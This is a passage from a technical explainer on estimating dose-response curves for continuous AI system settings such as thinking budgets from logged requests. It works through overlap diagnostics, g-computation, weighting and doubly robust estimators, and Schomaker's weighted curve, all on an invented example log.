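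It can also be too strict with a large log. A log of a million requests would contain about 3,400 hard requests with budgets between 1.5 and 2.5. That is plenty for estimating how often they succeed, but a budget of 2 would still count as unsupported.

A simple remedy is to report counts beside the ratio. These can be calculated from a second diagnostic that Schomaker and colleagues suggest, the estimated probability that a unit's setting falls within a small window around a. For hard requests and a window from 1.5 to 2.5, that probability is 0.8%, and multiplying it by the number of hard requests gives the expected count. The analyst has to decide how wide a window is reasonable, but thinking about whether budgets of 1.5 and 2.5 have nearly the same effect is easier than thinking about a density.

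The 95% rule also works poorly when a group's settings follow a uniform distribution. Suppose an operator assigns each request a random budget, with all values between 2,000 and 8,000 tokens equally likely. The resulting log is excellent for estimating the curve. But because the density is the same everywhere in that range, any set of budgets that holds 95% of the probability qualifies as a highest-density region. If the analyst estimates the density from the log, random error in the estimate will determine which budgets the rule marks as unsupported. A fixed cutoff works better here because the true density is 0.17 per thousand tokens across the whole range.

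### Requests that sit at a default

The methods above assume that settings vary smoothly, but most users of an AI system never change them. WildChat is an extreme case, where the temperature was almost always at its default. The distribution of such a setting combines a spike at the default with a continuous spread of other values.

A spike, where many requests share exactly the same setting, has no density in the ordinary sense. Suppose 80% of requests have a budget of exactly 4,000 tokens. Their density is 0.8 per thousand tokens in a bin one thousand tokens wide, but 8 per thousand tokens in a bin a tenth as wide. Because the density depends on the bin width, comparing it with a cutoff is meaningless. The wider bin also makes a budget of 4,300 tokens look well supported, even if no one has ever used it. Fitting a normal curve would cause a similar error by spreading the spike over neighboring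 budgets.

Highest-density regions can also be misleading. If 96% of requests use the default budget, the 95% region contains only the default, and every other budget counts as unsupported for everyone. This would happen even in a log of a million requests, where 40,000 used other budgets.

One way around this is to model the two parts separately. The analyst first estimates the probability that a request with covariates L keeps the default, for instance with logistic regression. Then the analyst estimates the density of the setting among requests with non-default settings, and checks support within that group. The analyst also needs to check the counts. If only 40 requests of some kind have non-default settings, they can't support a detailed curve, whatever their 95% highest-density region looks like. This two-part check is a proposed adaptation for AI logs, and it addresses only support,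 not confounding from users' own choices.

### Text among the covariates

Prompts make overlap harder to obtain, partly because nearly every prompt is unique, so any estimate of g(a | L) has to rely on data from similar prompts.

The other reason would remain even in an infinitely large log. The better L predicts the router's choice of setting, the less the setting varies for a given L. Suppose prompt length explains half of the variance in budgets within each difficulty class of the invented log. Once L includes length, the standard deviation drops from 1.5 to 1.06 thousand tokens, and the width of each 95% region drops from 5.9 to 4.2 thousand. If L includes the full text and the text completely determines the budget, each region shrinks to a single point. Leaving the text out of L would restore the appearance of overlap, but it could also omit a confounder. If adjusting for the router's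 logged difficulty score is enough, using the score in place of the text avoids this problem.

*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) addresses a related problem, estimating how good a newer model's text answers are from human ratings of other models' answers. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small differences between models multiply. If each of an answer's 500 tokens is 1% more likely under the newer model, the whole answer is about 145 times more likely. The method therefore compares answers by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. Two models' answers can overlap in that space even if they have no sentences in common.

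To check the overlap, they measured the distance from each of the newer model's answers to the nearest rated answer and to the nearest other answer from the same model. They then divided the first average distance by the second. A ratio near 1 indicates good coverage. The ratio was 0.98 on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of answers. It was between 5.7 and 5.9 on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for models that score answers, and their estimates there had larger errors.

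Two datasets are too few to show that the ratio predicts error. A high ratio can mean that the target answers are close together, rather than that the rated answers are unusually far from them. The distance to the nearest rated answer was similar on both datasets, at about 0.86 and 0.95, but the distances among the newer model's own answers were about 0.87 on Chatbot Arena and only 0.16 on RewardBench 2.

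An analyst could adapt this check to prompts. For a budget of 2, they would measure the embedding distance from each prompt to the nearest prompt logged with a budget near 2, and compare it with the distance to the nearest prompt logged at any budget. This would be useful only if the embedding captures difficulty. Two prompts about prime numbers can be close together in the embedding even if one asks for an example and the other for a hard proof.

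### Whether the diagnostics predict error

Another common diagnostic is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted observations that would be about as informative as the weighted ones. For weights w, it is (Σw)²/Σw². If 100 observations have equal weights, it is 100. If one has weight 100 and the other 99 have weight 1, it is about 4.

In an invented log of 10,000 requests, about 1,300 have budgets between 1.5 and 2.5. To represent the full traffic, we weight them so that the roughly 34 hard requests count for 40% of the total, which reduces the effective sample size to about 200. About 1,700 requests have budgets around 4, and their effective sample size is 1,550. About 450 requests have budgets around 8, but their effective sample size is only 20 because about seven easy requests have to represent 60% of the traffic.

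Unlike the non-overlap ratio, the effective sample size grows with the log. But it can be seriously misleading when the log lacks a whole group of requests. *Causal Judge Evaluation*, a framework for evaluating language models with AI judges, also warns about this. If no hard requests had budgets near 2, the 1,265 easy ones would have equal weights and an effective sample size of 1,265. The diagnostic would look better, although the data would contain no information about 40% of the traffic.

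*Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly the effective sample size can fall for an AI setting. The setting is N in best-of-N sampling, where a model writes N answers and a scoring model picks the best one. The paper estimates accuracy at different values of N from logs in which each of 3,973 math problems had one randomly chosen answer marked right or wrong. Every marked answer was a single sample, so the logs covered only N = 1. Estimates for larger N are still possible because the selected answer is always one the model could have written on its own. The method gives more weight to marked answers that rank high among the model's answers to the same problem.

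A random answer is seldom the best of 256, so most of the data become irrelevant as N grows. When N is 1, the effective sample size is the full 3,973. It was down to roughly 25 when N reached 256. Doubling N to 512 left roughly 10, and 99.5% of the problems then had no weight at all.

As a result, at N = 256, the main estimator's nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true accuracy in only 75% to 90% of repetitions, depending on the models. A simpler weighting estimator's intervals contained it 92% to 95% of the time, but they were more than 0.6 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. Schweisthal and colleagues built these logs from stored answers and randomly chose which answers to mark, so there was no confounding. A thinking budget also lacks the structure that makes single samples informative about larger N. If no request had a budget of 8, we can't estimate what would happen at 8 by reweighting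 the log.

A broader test of whether such diagnostics predict error comes from outside AI systems. In *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, Li (2026) studied rules that decide which people should receive a treatment, such as a marketing offer, when only a fixed share can have it. Li created artificial logs from marketing, employment and partly simulated data to compare estimates with a reference value. Across 540 combinations of dataset, rule and logging conditions, the error of a weighting estimator tended to be larger where the effective sample size was smaller, but the relationship was loose (correlation −0.41).

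The correlation was much weaker within a single log, which is all an operator usually has. When Li compared different rules on the same log, the median correlation was −0.11, and it had the expected sign in only 58% of logs. A plot of support against the setting for a dose-response curve is also a comparison within one log, so the same weakness may apply. The plot may do better than Li's result suggests, because support can range from complete to nonexistent across budgets, and Li found a stronger correlation (−0.30) under the logging conditions where overlap varied most within a log. No one appears to have tested this for a continuous AI setting. Li also found that a threshold for the effective sample size that worked on some datasets did not carry over to others, so no single threshold is reliable for every log.

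These results assume that the analyst knows the probability of each logged action. With known probabilities, the weighting estimator was off by more than 10% in 6% of cases. When Li estimated the probabilities instead, that share rose to between 37% and 63%, depending on the model used to estimate them. An estimator that also used a model of the outcome was barely affected.

The crudest probability model gave everyone the same chance of treatment, and it reversed the diagnostic, so errors were larger where the estimated effective sample size was higher. The median error was 0.037 among the quarter of cases with the lowest estimated effective sample size and 0.349 among the quarter with the highest. Equal probabilities make all the weights equal, so the effective sample size is the number of logged actions that agree with the rule. In Li's logs, agreement was highest where the true probabilities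 were most extreme. An operator who controls the router can avoid this problem by logging the probability with which the router chose each setting, or the density if the setting is continuous.

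## Estimating the curve by g-computation

The raw averages in the invented log are wrong even at budgets that the log supports well. G-computation corrects them by estimating a success rate for each kind of request and then averaging those rates over all the traffic.

### From potential outcomes to logged ones

The dose-response curve m(a) = E(Y^a) is an average of potential outcomes, most of which nobody observed. Three steps turn it into something the log can supply:

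1. **E(Y^a) = E[E(Y^a | L)].** The average over all requests equals the average of the group averages, if each group counts in proportion to its size. This is arithmetic and needs no assumption.
2. **E[E(Y^a | L)] = E[E(Y^a | A = a, L)].** Exchangeability allows us to look only at the requests in each group that received setting a, because the rest of the group would have done equally well at a, on average. Positivity is also necessary here, since otherwise a group might have no such requests.
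3. **E[E(Y^a | A = a, L)] = E[E(Y | A = a, L)].** Consistency allows us to replace the potential outcome with the logged one, because the two are the same for requests that received a.

The result is m(a) = E[E(Y | A = a, L)]. The inner expectation is the success rate among requests with covariates L and setting a. The outer expectation averages that rate over all requests, including those that received other settings.

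At a budget of 4, easy requests succeed at a rate of 0.90 and hard ones at 0.52, so the formula gives 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.52 = 0.748, which is the true value. The raw average of 0.80 uses the same two rates but weights hard requests at only 25%, their share of the requests logged at that budget.

If an unrecorded confounder violates exchangeability, the formula still has a value, but that value isn't the effect of the setting. *Nonparametric methods for doubly robust estimation of continuous treatment effects* (Kennedy, Ma and colleagues, 2015) calls it an adjusted measure of association. If positivity fails, the formula is undefined unless, as Schomaker and colleagues note, the analyst assumes a parametric model, which is an equation of a fixed form, such as a straight line.

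### The algorithm

With many covariates, few requests share exactly the same values, so the analyst needs a model to estimate the success rates. The procedure has five steps:

1. Fit a model μ̂(a, L) that predicts the outcome from the setting and the covariates.
2. Pick a setting a. Give every request in the log that setting, leave its covariates as they were, and predict its outcome.
3. Average the predictions over all requests. This is the estimate of m(a).
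4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 over a grid of settings, such as every 500 tokens from 2,000 to 8,000.
5. Draw a new sample of the same size from the log, with replacement, and repeat steps 1 to 4. After several hundred rounds, the middle 95% of the estimates at each setting forms an approximate 95% interval. This is the bootstrap.

Each bootstrap round has to refit the model, or the interval will leave out the uncertainty in the fit. If some users sent many requests, resampling whole users is better, because one user's requests tend to resemble each other.

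The model in step 1 must also allow the setting's effect to vary between requests. If we fit the invented log with one slope for the budget and a fixed gap between easy and hard requests, the slope would fall between the easy requests' slope of zero and the hard requests' slope of 0.04. The estimate at a budget of 4 would then be about 0.78 instead of 0.748. A check of support would not reveal this error, because the log has plenty of data at that budget.

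If we instead fit a separate line to each kind of request, over the budgets that the log supports for it, we get these estimates:

| Budget (thousand tokens) | Raw average | G-computation | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.716 | 0.572 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.748 | 0.748 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.812 | 0.812 |

The estimate at 8 is right because the true success rate for easy requests is flat, like the line fitted to them. At 2, the line for hard requests predicts a success rate of 0.60 + 0.04 × (2 − 6) = 0.44, but the true rate is 0.08 because the model runs out of tokens at settings below 3. The estimate at 2 is therefore 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.44 = 0.716, which is 0.144 too high.

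### A number for every setting

The algorithm's output doesn't distinguish the estimate at 2 from the estimate at 4. Step 2 produces a prediction for any setting, including a budget of 2 for hard requests, and step 5 puts an interval around it. With a log of 10,000 requests, the 95% interval at 2 would run from about 0.69 to 0.74, far from the true 0.572. With a million requests, it would narrow to about 0.714 to 0.718. The bootstrap measures how much the fitted line would vary between samples. It doesn't account for the error that results if the true relationship bends where the line continues straight.

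Including the few hard requests with low budgets in the fit does little to correct the line. In a log of 10,000 requests, about 90 of the 4,000 hard requests have budgets below 3, and including them lowers the prediction at a budget of 2 only from 0.44 to 0.41.

Bao and Schomaker explain why such errors persist. Let f(L) be the share of units with covariates L. A regression that minimizes squared error gives an error at setting a and covariates L a weight of

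g(a | L) × f(L),

so errors at rare settings hardly affect the fit. But the curve at a averages the predictions with weight f(L) alone. In the invented log, hard requests with budgets below 3 are about 1% of the data used to fit the model, but predictions for hard requests make up 40% of the estimate at 2.

Testing the model on held-out requests is unlikely to reveal the error, because they also include few hard requests with budgets between 1.5 and 2.5. A held-out set of 2,000 would contain about seven.

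A more flexible model could fit the drop if the log were large enough, but no log will show the drop if the router never gives hard requests a budget below 3. In that case, a model built from decision trees would predict roughly the success rate it found near 3, about 0.48, for hard requests at every lower budget, and the estimate at 2 would be 0.732. Both this model and the straight line would be wrong at 2, even though they could fit the log equally well.

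Bao and Schomaker's first simulation tests this where the truth is known. They drew 1,000 datasets of 1,000 units each. A single covariate L was normal with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. The dose was normal with mean 10 + 0.7L and standard deviation 3, so most doses were between 6 and 18. The outcome depended on the dose through a straight line, a logarithm or a sine wave. They estimated the standard curve by g-computation with a parametric outcome model.

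The estimates were close to the truth for all three shapes in the middle of the dose range, but at the extremes they stayed accurate only for the straight line. We calculate that a straight line fitted to a very large sample from the sine version would be within about 0.1 of the true curve at doses of 12 and 15, but 0.9 too high at a dose of 20 and 4 too high at 25. Someone who checked only the well-supported doses would have little reason to doubt the line.

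The simulation is a limited guide to the size of the bias, for two reasons. What Bao and Schomaker call absolute bias is the average distance between estimate and truth, so it also includes random error, which grows at the extremes even when the model is right. And their printed formula for the logarithmic version is undefined at doses of 10 or less, which would be about a quarter of all doses, so they presumably simulated with a different formula. The contrast between the straight line and the sine wave doesn't depend on the logarithmic formula.

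### Estimators that model the setting

G-computation depends entirely on the outcome model. Other estimators replace or supplement it with a model of how units came to have their settings, the conditional density g(a | L).

One approach uses the density as a **generalized propensity score**. The analyst predicts the outcome from the setting and this one score instead of all the covariates, then averages the predictions as before. This simplifies the outcome model when there are many covariates, but it doesn't supply the missing data. At a budget of 2, hard requests have a score of 0.0076 and easy requests have a score of 0.213. Predicting success at that budget and a score of 0.0076 requires outcomes from hard requests with budgets near 2, and the logs contain almost none. Schomaker and colleagues add that the confidence intervals may not be valid when analysts estimate the score with machine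 learning.

**Inverse-density weighting** gives each request a weight of g(A) / g(A | L), where g(A) is the density of its setting among all requests. A request counts for more if its setting is unusual for its kind. The analyst then fits a weighted regression of the outcome on the setting. At a budget of 2, a hard request has a weight of 17.2 and an easy one 0.61.

Unlike the straight line, this method relies on what happened to hard requests with budgets near 2, so with enough data it would show the drop. But in a log of 10,000, about 34 such requests carry 40% of the weight, and one extra success among them would raise the estimate by about 0.012. Schomaker and colleagues call inverse densities "volatile" for this reason. If the router gave hard requests a budget of at least 3, there would be none near 2 to weight, and the weighted average at 2 would be the easy requests' 0.90, even further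 from the truth than the 0.716 from g-computation.

Kennedy and colleagues combine the two models in a **doubly robust** estimator, which is accurate in large samples if either model is right. First, they replace each outcome with a pseudo-outcome:

ξ = m̂(A) + [g(A) / g(A | L)] × [Y − μ̂(A, L)]

The first term is the g-computation estimate at the request's own setting. The second is the outcome model's error for that request, multiplied by the inverse-density weight. The method then fits a smooth curve to the pseudo-outcomes as a function of the setting.

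In the invented log, this corrects the estimate at a budget of 2. Hard requests with that budget succeed 0.36 less often than the line predicts. After weighting, they account for 40% of the correction, so the pseudo-outcomes average 0.716 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.572, the true success rate. But individual pseudo-outcomes are extreme. A hard request with a budget of 2 has a pseudo-outcome of about −6.9 if it fails and about 10.4 if it succeeds, although the outcome can only be 0 or 1. With few such requests, the estimated success rate can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Kennedy and colleagues offer a version that keeps the estimate within that range, but it cannot add information about the rare requests.

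If the logs had no hard requests with a budget of 2, the correction would have no errors from hard requests to use. The easy requests' errors average zero, so the estimate would stay at 0.716. This is why Kennedy and colleagues' guarantees require positivity. Double robustness protects against mistakes in one of the two models, but not against missing data.

Where positivity holds, the protection is substantial. Kennedy and colleagues simulated 500 datasets of 10,000 units with a yes-or-no outcome, and deliberately misspecified one or both models. These are the average biases, in percentage points:

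| Correct model | G-computation | Inverse-density weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Outcome only | 0.02 | 2.36 | 0.20 |
| Setting only | 2.65 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Neither | 2.65 | 2.36 | 1.81 |

These averages exclude 10% of the distribution at the boundaries of the dose range, so they describe the middle of the curve and not the sparse ends, where the choice of estimator matters most. The doubly robust estimates offer protection against a wrong outcome model, but when both models were right, their typical error was 0.78 points, compared with 0.47 for g-computation.

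Running more than one estimator is still useful. Kennedy and colleagues used all three on data from 2,976 American hospitals to estimate how nurse staffing affects the chance of a penalty for excess readmissions. The curves were similar, with a chance of about 73% below five nursing hours per patient day and about 60% at 11 hours. In the invented log, g-computation and weighting would disagree at a budget of 2, so the analyst would know that at least one was wrong.

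### Why the whole curve needs so much data

The error in many estimates shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations, so four times as much data halves the error. Statisticians call this the root-n rate. The overall success rate in a log behaves this way because every request contributes to it.

Unless we assume something about the shape of a dose-response curve for a continuous setting, the error in estimating it generally shrinks more slowly than n^(−1/2), where n is the number of logged requests. Hardly any requests have a budget of exactly 4,000 tokens, so the estimate there has to use requests with budgets within some distance h. The number of such requests is roughly proportional to n × h, so a small h leaves few to average and makes the random error large. A large h includes requests whose budgets have different effects, which causes a bias of about h² for a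 smooth curve. As the log grows, the best h shrinks slowly, in proportion to n^(−1/5), and the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/5). Halving the error then takes about 5.7 times as much data, compared with 4 times at the n^(−1/2) rate, and reducing it to a tenth takes about 316 times as much, compared with 100.

The outcome and density models also introduce error. In g-computation, the outcome model's error generally carries over in full to the curve. In the doubly robust estimator, the two models' errors are multiplied together, so they add very little error to the curve when each model is only slightly wrong. Kennedy and colleagues show that their estimator can reach the n^(−2/5) rate even when one of the models improves much more slowly. Reaching that rate still requires positivity and becomes harder with many continuous covariates.

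Assuming a shape for the curve restores the root-n rate. If success is linear in the budget, requests at 3 and at 8 both help to estimate it at 4, so no window is needed. The same assumption makes the interval around 0.716 narrow, because it lets us predict success at 2 precisely from requests with larger budgets. Named effort levels allow the root-n rate without an assumed shape, because many requests share exactly the same level.

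### Models trained on synthetic datasets

A newer approach replaces the chosen equation with a neural network trained on many simulated datasets. In *Causal Foundation Models with Continuous Treatments*, Stith, Barath and colleagues (2026) present CCPFN, which they describe as the first such model for continuous treatments. The network takes a user's dataset and, without further training, predicts how each unit's average outcome would change with the setting.

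Three random neural networks generated the covariates, settings and outcomes in CCPFN's training data. Because each dataset was simulated, the expected outcome at every setting was known. During training, CCPFN received only the settings that units had been given and their outcomes, and had to predict expected outcomes for other units at randomly chosen settings. It thereby learned which curves tend to go with which data in simulations of this kind.

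Stith and colleagues tested CCPFN on six datasets with simulated outcomes, five of which used real covariates. It had the best average rank, 2.8, among nine methods for estimating individual curves, and came first on two of the datasets. It narrowly beat three general-purpose models for tabular data, which had average ranks of 3.3, 3.5 and 4.3 when used to predict outcomes at each setting, as in step 2 of g-computation. CCPFN did worse at choosing the best dose for each individual, with an average rank of 6.0 among 12 methods, compared with 2.2 for ADMIT, a neural network trained separately on each dataset. An operator who wants to pick a budget for each request may care more about how well a method chooses doses.

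Those tests concern individual curves. To get m(a), the analyst would still have to average the predictions over all requests, and it is easy to misjudge the uncertainty of that average. Schulman, Bynum and Wald (2026), in *Unit-Level Aggregation Breaks Coverage in Causal Foundation Models*, studied CausalPFN, a similar model for treatments with two levels. On one benchmark, its calibrated 95% intervals for the average effect contained the truth in only 8 of 40 datasets. CausalPFN treats its errors for different units as independent, but a model that overestimates the effect for one unit tends to overestimate it for others too. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of an average over k units is 1 + (k − 1)ρ times what it would be if they were independent. With ρ = 0.02 and 4,802 units, it is about 97 times as large. Schulman and colleagues greatly improved the coverage by using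 models that predict the units' effects jointly. CCPFN comes with no method for averages, so an analyst who built an interval from its separate predictions could also wrongly treat the errors as independent.

The learned assumptions can also cause bias when the data are adequate. In *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, Mourao, Hajage and colleagues (2026) simulated medical data in which positivity and exchangeability held, again for two-level treatments. In one scenario, the true effect was −0.062. With samples of 200, g-computation with TabPFN, a general-purpose model trained on synthetic tables, was off by 0.043 on average, while a simple logistic regression was off by 0.005. One known cause of such errors is that a model built for prediction may give the treatment too little weight, which shrinks its estimated effect toward zero.

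*Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues, 2026) shows that these models can favor explanations with little confounding even as the sample grows, so more data may not remove the bias. The paper proposes a correction based on the same idea as the doubly robust estimator, but the correction assumes overlap between the two treatment groups.

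Where a log has no data, a model like CCPFN fills the gap with patterns typical of its training worlds. If sudden drops were rare in those worlds, it will probably continue the hard requests' curve smoothly below a budget of 3, much as the straight line does. Stith and colleagues designed the training worlds to satisfy positivity, so the model was trained on few cases where some units can never receive a setting. The model could still be more useful than a straight line if its predictions became visibly less certain in the gap. Stith and colleagues expect greater uncertainty where data are scarce but leave that question to future work.

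## Reweighting the estimand where support is thin

All the estimators so far target the same quantity, the average outcome if every request had setting a. At a budget of 2, that quantity depends on how often hard requests would succeed, but the log contains almost no hard requests with that budget. Schomaker and colleagues therefore estimate a different quantity. Their weighted curve matches the standard curve at settings that the data support for every request. Elsewhere, it gives less weight to the requests without support. We can test it on the invented log, where we know the true curve.

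### The weights

The standard curve averages the success rates E(Y | A = a, L) over all requests and counts every request equally. The weighted curve multiplies each rate by a weight before averaging:

m_w(a) = E[w(a, L) × E(Y | A = a, L)]

The weight w(a, L) depends on a cutoff c:

- If g(a | L) is above c, the weight is 1.
- Otherwise, the weight is g(a | L) / g(a), where g(a) is the density of the setting among all requests.

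At a budget of 2, hard requests have a density of 0.0076. This is below the cutoff of 0.01, so they lack support. Their weight is this density divided by the density among all requests, or 0.0076 / 0.131 = 0.058. Easy requests have a density of 0.213, which is above the cutoff, so they keep a weight of 1.

The ratio g(a | L) / g(a) is the inverse of the weight in inverse-density weighting, which multiplies the influence of a hard request at a budget of 2 by 17.2. The weighted curve divides that influence by 17.2, so the average again reflects the router's pattern of choices.

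### What the density ratio does to the average

Suppose we used the density ratio for every request, whatever its support. Let p(l) be the share of requests that have covariates l, and p(l | a) their share among the requests logged at setting a. Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(l | a) = g(a | l) × p(l) / g(a)

The weighted average therefore becomes

Σ E(Y | A = a, L = l) × [g(a | l) / g(a)] × p(l) = Σ E(Y | A = a, L = l) × p(l | a) = E(Y | A = a),

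where the sums run over all values of l. This is the raw average of the outcomes logged at a. The ratio has replaced the mix of requests in the whole log with the mix at that setting.

We can check this at a budget of 4. Hard requests make up 40% of the log, and their density ratio at that budget is 0.637. Their weight in the average is therefore 0.4 × 0.637 = 0.255, which matches their 25% share of the requests logged at 4. The weighted average is 0.80, the same as the misleading raw average we started with.

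The weighted curve mixes a causal quantity with a plain association. Requests with support contribute their average potential outcome at a, while requests without support contribute in proportion to how often they appear at a in the log. The cutoff c determines how much of each goes in. If c is zero, the curve is the standard one wherever positivity holds, and if c is higher than every density in the data, the curve is the raw average.

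### The curve on the invented log

For a single setting, the estimate needs the outcome model from g-computation and two densities:

1. Estimate g(a | L) and g(a), and calculate each request's weight at setting a.
2. Predict each request's outcome at a with the fitted outcome model μ̂(a, L).
3. Take the weighted mean of the predictions, Σ wᵢ μ̂(a, Lᵢ) / Σ wᵢ.
4. Repeat for other settings, and bootstrap the whole procedure to get intervals.

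The table uses the true densities, a cutoff of 0.01 and the straight lines we fitted earlier. Those lines give a success rate of 0.44 for hard requests at a budget of 2.

| Budget (thousand tokens) | Weight of easy requests | Weight of hard requests | Average weight | Without dividing by the weights | Weighted mean | True curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.058 | 0.623 | 0.550 | 0.883 | 0.572 |
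| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.748 | 0.748 | 0.748 |
| 8 | 0.023 | 1 | 0.414 | 0.285 | 0.687 | 0.812 |

The formula for m_w(a) doesn't divide by the average weight. At a budget of 2 it gives 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.058 × 0.44 = 0.550. But the average weight is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.058 = 0.623, so 0.550 is not an average success rate for any group of requests. If we coded failure as 1 instead of success, the same formula would give a failure rate of 0.073, and the two rates would add up to 0.623 instead of 1.

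It's a coincidence that 0.550 is close to the true value of 0.572. Leaving out 38% of the weight has the same effect as counting that share as failures, and most hard requests do fail at a budget of 2. The formula gives 0.285 at a budget of 8, even though both kinds of request succeed at least 68% of the time at that budget.

The published algorithm avoids this problem by dividing by the sum of the weights, which gives 0.550 / 0.623 = 0.883. Schomaker and colleagues describe the weighted mean of the outcomes as identical to the mean of the weighted outcomes. The two are equal if the weights average 1, as they do when every request has a weight of 1 or every request has the density ratio as its weight. When some requests have a weight of 1 and others have the density ratio, the weights generally don't average 1, and coding the formula directly gives a different curve from following the algorithm.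 We use the weighted mean from here on.

### Why the weighted curve falls while the true curve rises

Between budgets of 2 and 8, the weighted curve falls from 0.883 to 0.687, while the true curve rises from 0.572 to 0.812. As with the raw averages, difficulty confounds the comparison between budgets, even though the outcome model adjusts for it. At a budget of 2, hard requests account for 3.7% of the total weight instead of 40%, so the curve mostly describes easy requests, which succeed 90% of the time. At 8, easy requests account for 3.4% instead of 60%, so the curve mostly describes hard requests.

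An operator who read this as an ordinary dose-response curve would make the same mistake as one who trusted the raw averages. They would expect success to rise to 0.88 if every budget were cut to 2, and would think that raising every budget from 4 to 8 does harm, when it would help.

The estimate of 0.883 is off the true curve because the estimator targets a weighted mean. If we replace the fitted line's 0.44 with the hard requests' true success rate of 0.08, the weighted mean at a budget of 2 only falls to 0.869, so the estimate is within about 0.01 of its target. In simulations of such methods, low bias can therefore mean that an estimator recovers the weighted curve rather than the effect of giving everyone the setting.

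A plot with more budgets would show two sudden jumps in the curve, warning readers that the estimand changes at those points. Hard requests have support above a budget of about 2.16, and easy requests have it below about 6.84. Between those budgets, every weight is 1 and the curve correctly rises from 0.72 to 0.79. Just below 2.16, the weight of hard requests drops from 1 to 0.07, and the curve jumps from 0.72 to 0.88. Just above 6.84, the curve drops from 0.79 to 0.67. The thinking budget itself has no such effect at either point.

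With only two kinds of request, the jumps are easy to see on a fine grid. In a real log with many covariates, different requests would lose support at different budgets, and the jumps would merge into a slope that could easily be mistaken for an effect of the setting. We would therefore plot the share of requests with weights other than 1 beneath the curve, or shade the background, as Schomaker and colleagues do in their main plot for efavirenz. Their darkest shading marks concentrations at which more than half of the observations have an estimated density below 0.01.

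### Choosing the cutoff and showing several

Schomaker and colleagues recommend choosing cutoffs low enough to detect thin support without changing the weights of too many units at too many settings. They also recommend showing the weighted curve beside the standard one, possibly for several values of c, because an estimated density near zero could reflect either a structural or a practical failure of positivity. If the failure is structural, meaning a child could never have the concentration, there is a strong case for changing the question. If it is practical, meaning the concentration is possible but absent from a small sample, extrapolating may be better. Using the standard curve means treating every setting as possible for everyone, and raising c means treating more settings as impossible.

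In the efavirenz data, the weighted curves were flatter than the standard curve near zero, where support was thin. Schomaker and colleagues judged that this would not change the main conclusion about the lowest concentration to target for keeping the probability of treatment failure below 10%. This reduces one source of doubt, but the sample was small and the analysis still depended on having recorded the right confounders.

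The same comparison on the invented log looks like this:

| Budget (thousand tokens) | Standard curve | c = 0.001 | c = 0.01 | c = 1 | True curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.716 | 0.716 | 0.883 | 0.889 | 0.572 |
| 4 | 0.748 | 0.748 | 0.748 | 0.803 | 0.748 |
| 8 | 0.812 | 0.812 | 0.687 | 0.683 | 0.812 |

No density in this log exceeds 0.27, so c = 1 gives the raw averages, apart from a small error at a budget of 2, where the fitted line is wrong. At a budget of 4, the estimate is the same for the two lower cutoffs, which is a good sign. At budgets of 2 and 8, the estimates change by more than 0.12 between c = 0.001 and c = 0.01, so the answer there depends on requests we can't learn about from the log.

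But the operator can't tell from the disagreement which curve to believe. At 8, the standard curve is exactly right and raising the cutoff makes the estimate worse. At 2, the estimates range from 0.716 to 0.889, all above the true value of 0.572, and the weighted ones are further off than the standard one. The set of curves is therefore a check on sensitivity and doesn't give bounds on the true value.

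Estimates near a cutoff are also unstable. At a budget of 8, the easy requests' density is 0.00103, just above the cutoff of 0.001. If that density were estimated slightly lower, the curve would drop from 0.812 to 0.687. Across bootstrap samples, the estimated density could fall on either side of the cutoff, giving two clusters of curve estimates with few in between. Schomaker and colleagues use the bootstrap for their intervals but say that interval estimation for the weighted curve needs more work.

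A fixed cutoff also makes the curve depend on the unit of measurement. With c = 0.01, the weighting formula would give the raw averages at every budget if we recorded budgets in single tokens, but the standard estimates at all three budgets in the table if we recorded them in millions of tokens. *Causal Inference with Continuous (Multiple Time Point) Interventions* (Schomaker, 2026) documents the R package CICI, which implements the method and uses 0.01 as its default cutoff. The function accepts several cutoffs at once, so plotting curves for more than one takes little extra work.

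### The case for the weighted curve

The weighted curve has two advantages. It equals the standard curve wherever every unit has support, so the original question stays the same where the data are sufficient to answer it. It also doesn't require positivity. If the router never gave hard requests a budget below 3, the straight line and the model built from decision trees would give different success rates for those requests at 2. The weighted curve would give hard requests zero weight at that budget, so the extrapolations would not affect it and both models would give 0.90.

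However, that 0.90 is the success rate for easy requests only. It no longer depends on a guess about hard requests because the reweighting excludes them.

The estimate still depends on both models. Schomaker and colleagues note that the weights and the outcome predictions must both be consistent, meaning they approach the right values as the data grow. The method is therefore not doubly robust.

Weighting by g(a) alone, as some related methods do, would not solve the problem, because every request at a given setting would get the same weight and the mix of requests there would stay the same. In Schomaker and colleagues' efavirenz example, many children may have concentrations near 0.5 milligrams per litre even if none of the very slow metabolizers do.

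### No single intervention behind it

Bao and Schomaker object that the weighted curve is hard to interpret. The standard curve describes the outcome of giving everyone setting a. When some units lack support, the weighted curve doesn't correspond to that action or to any other clear rule for assigning settings. Its meaning also depends on c and on how one views the reweighting. Michael Schomaker also co-wrote the paper that introduced the weighted curve.

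In Schomaker and colleagues' interpretation, units with support at setting a receive a, and the others receive individual settings that produce, on average, the outcomes typical of units observed at a. For efavirenz, slow metabolizers would keep whatever concentrations lead to the failure rate usually seen at 0.5 milligrams per litre.

This interpretation fails in the invented log. Requests logged at a budget of 2,000 tokens succeed 88% of the time. Hard requests would need about 13,000 tokens to succeed that often, so the point labeled 2 would describe a policy that gives them more than six times the labeled budget. At 8,000 tokens, the typical success rate is 68%, but no budget could give easy requests that rate, because they succeed 90% of the time at every budget.

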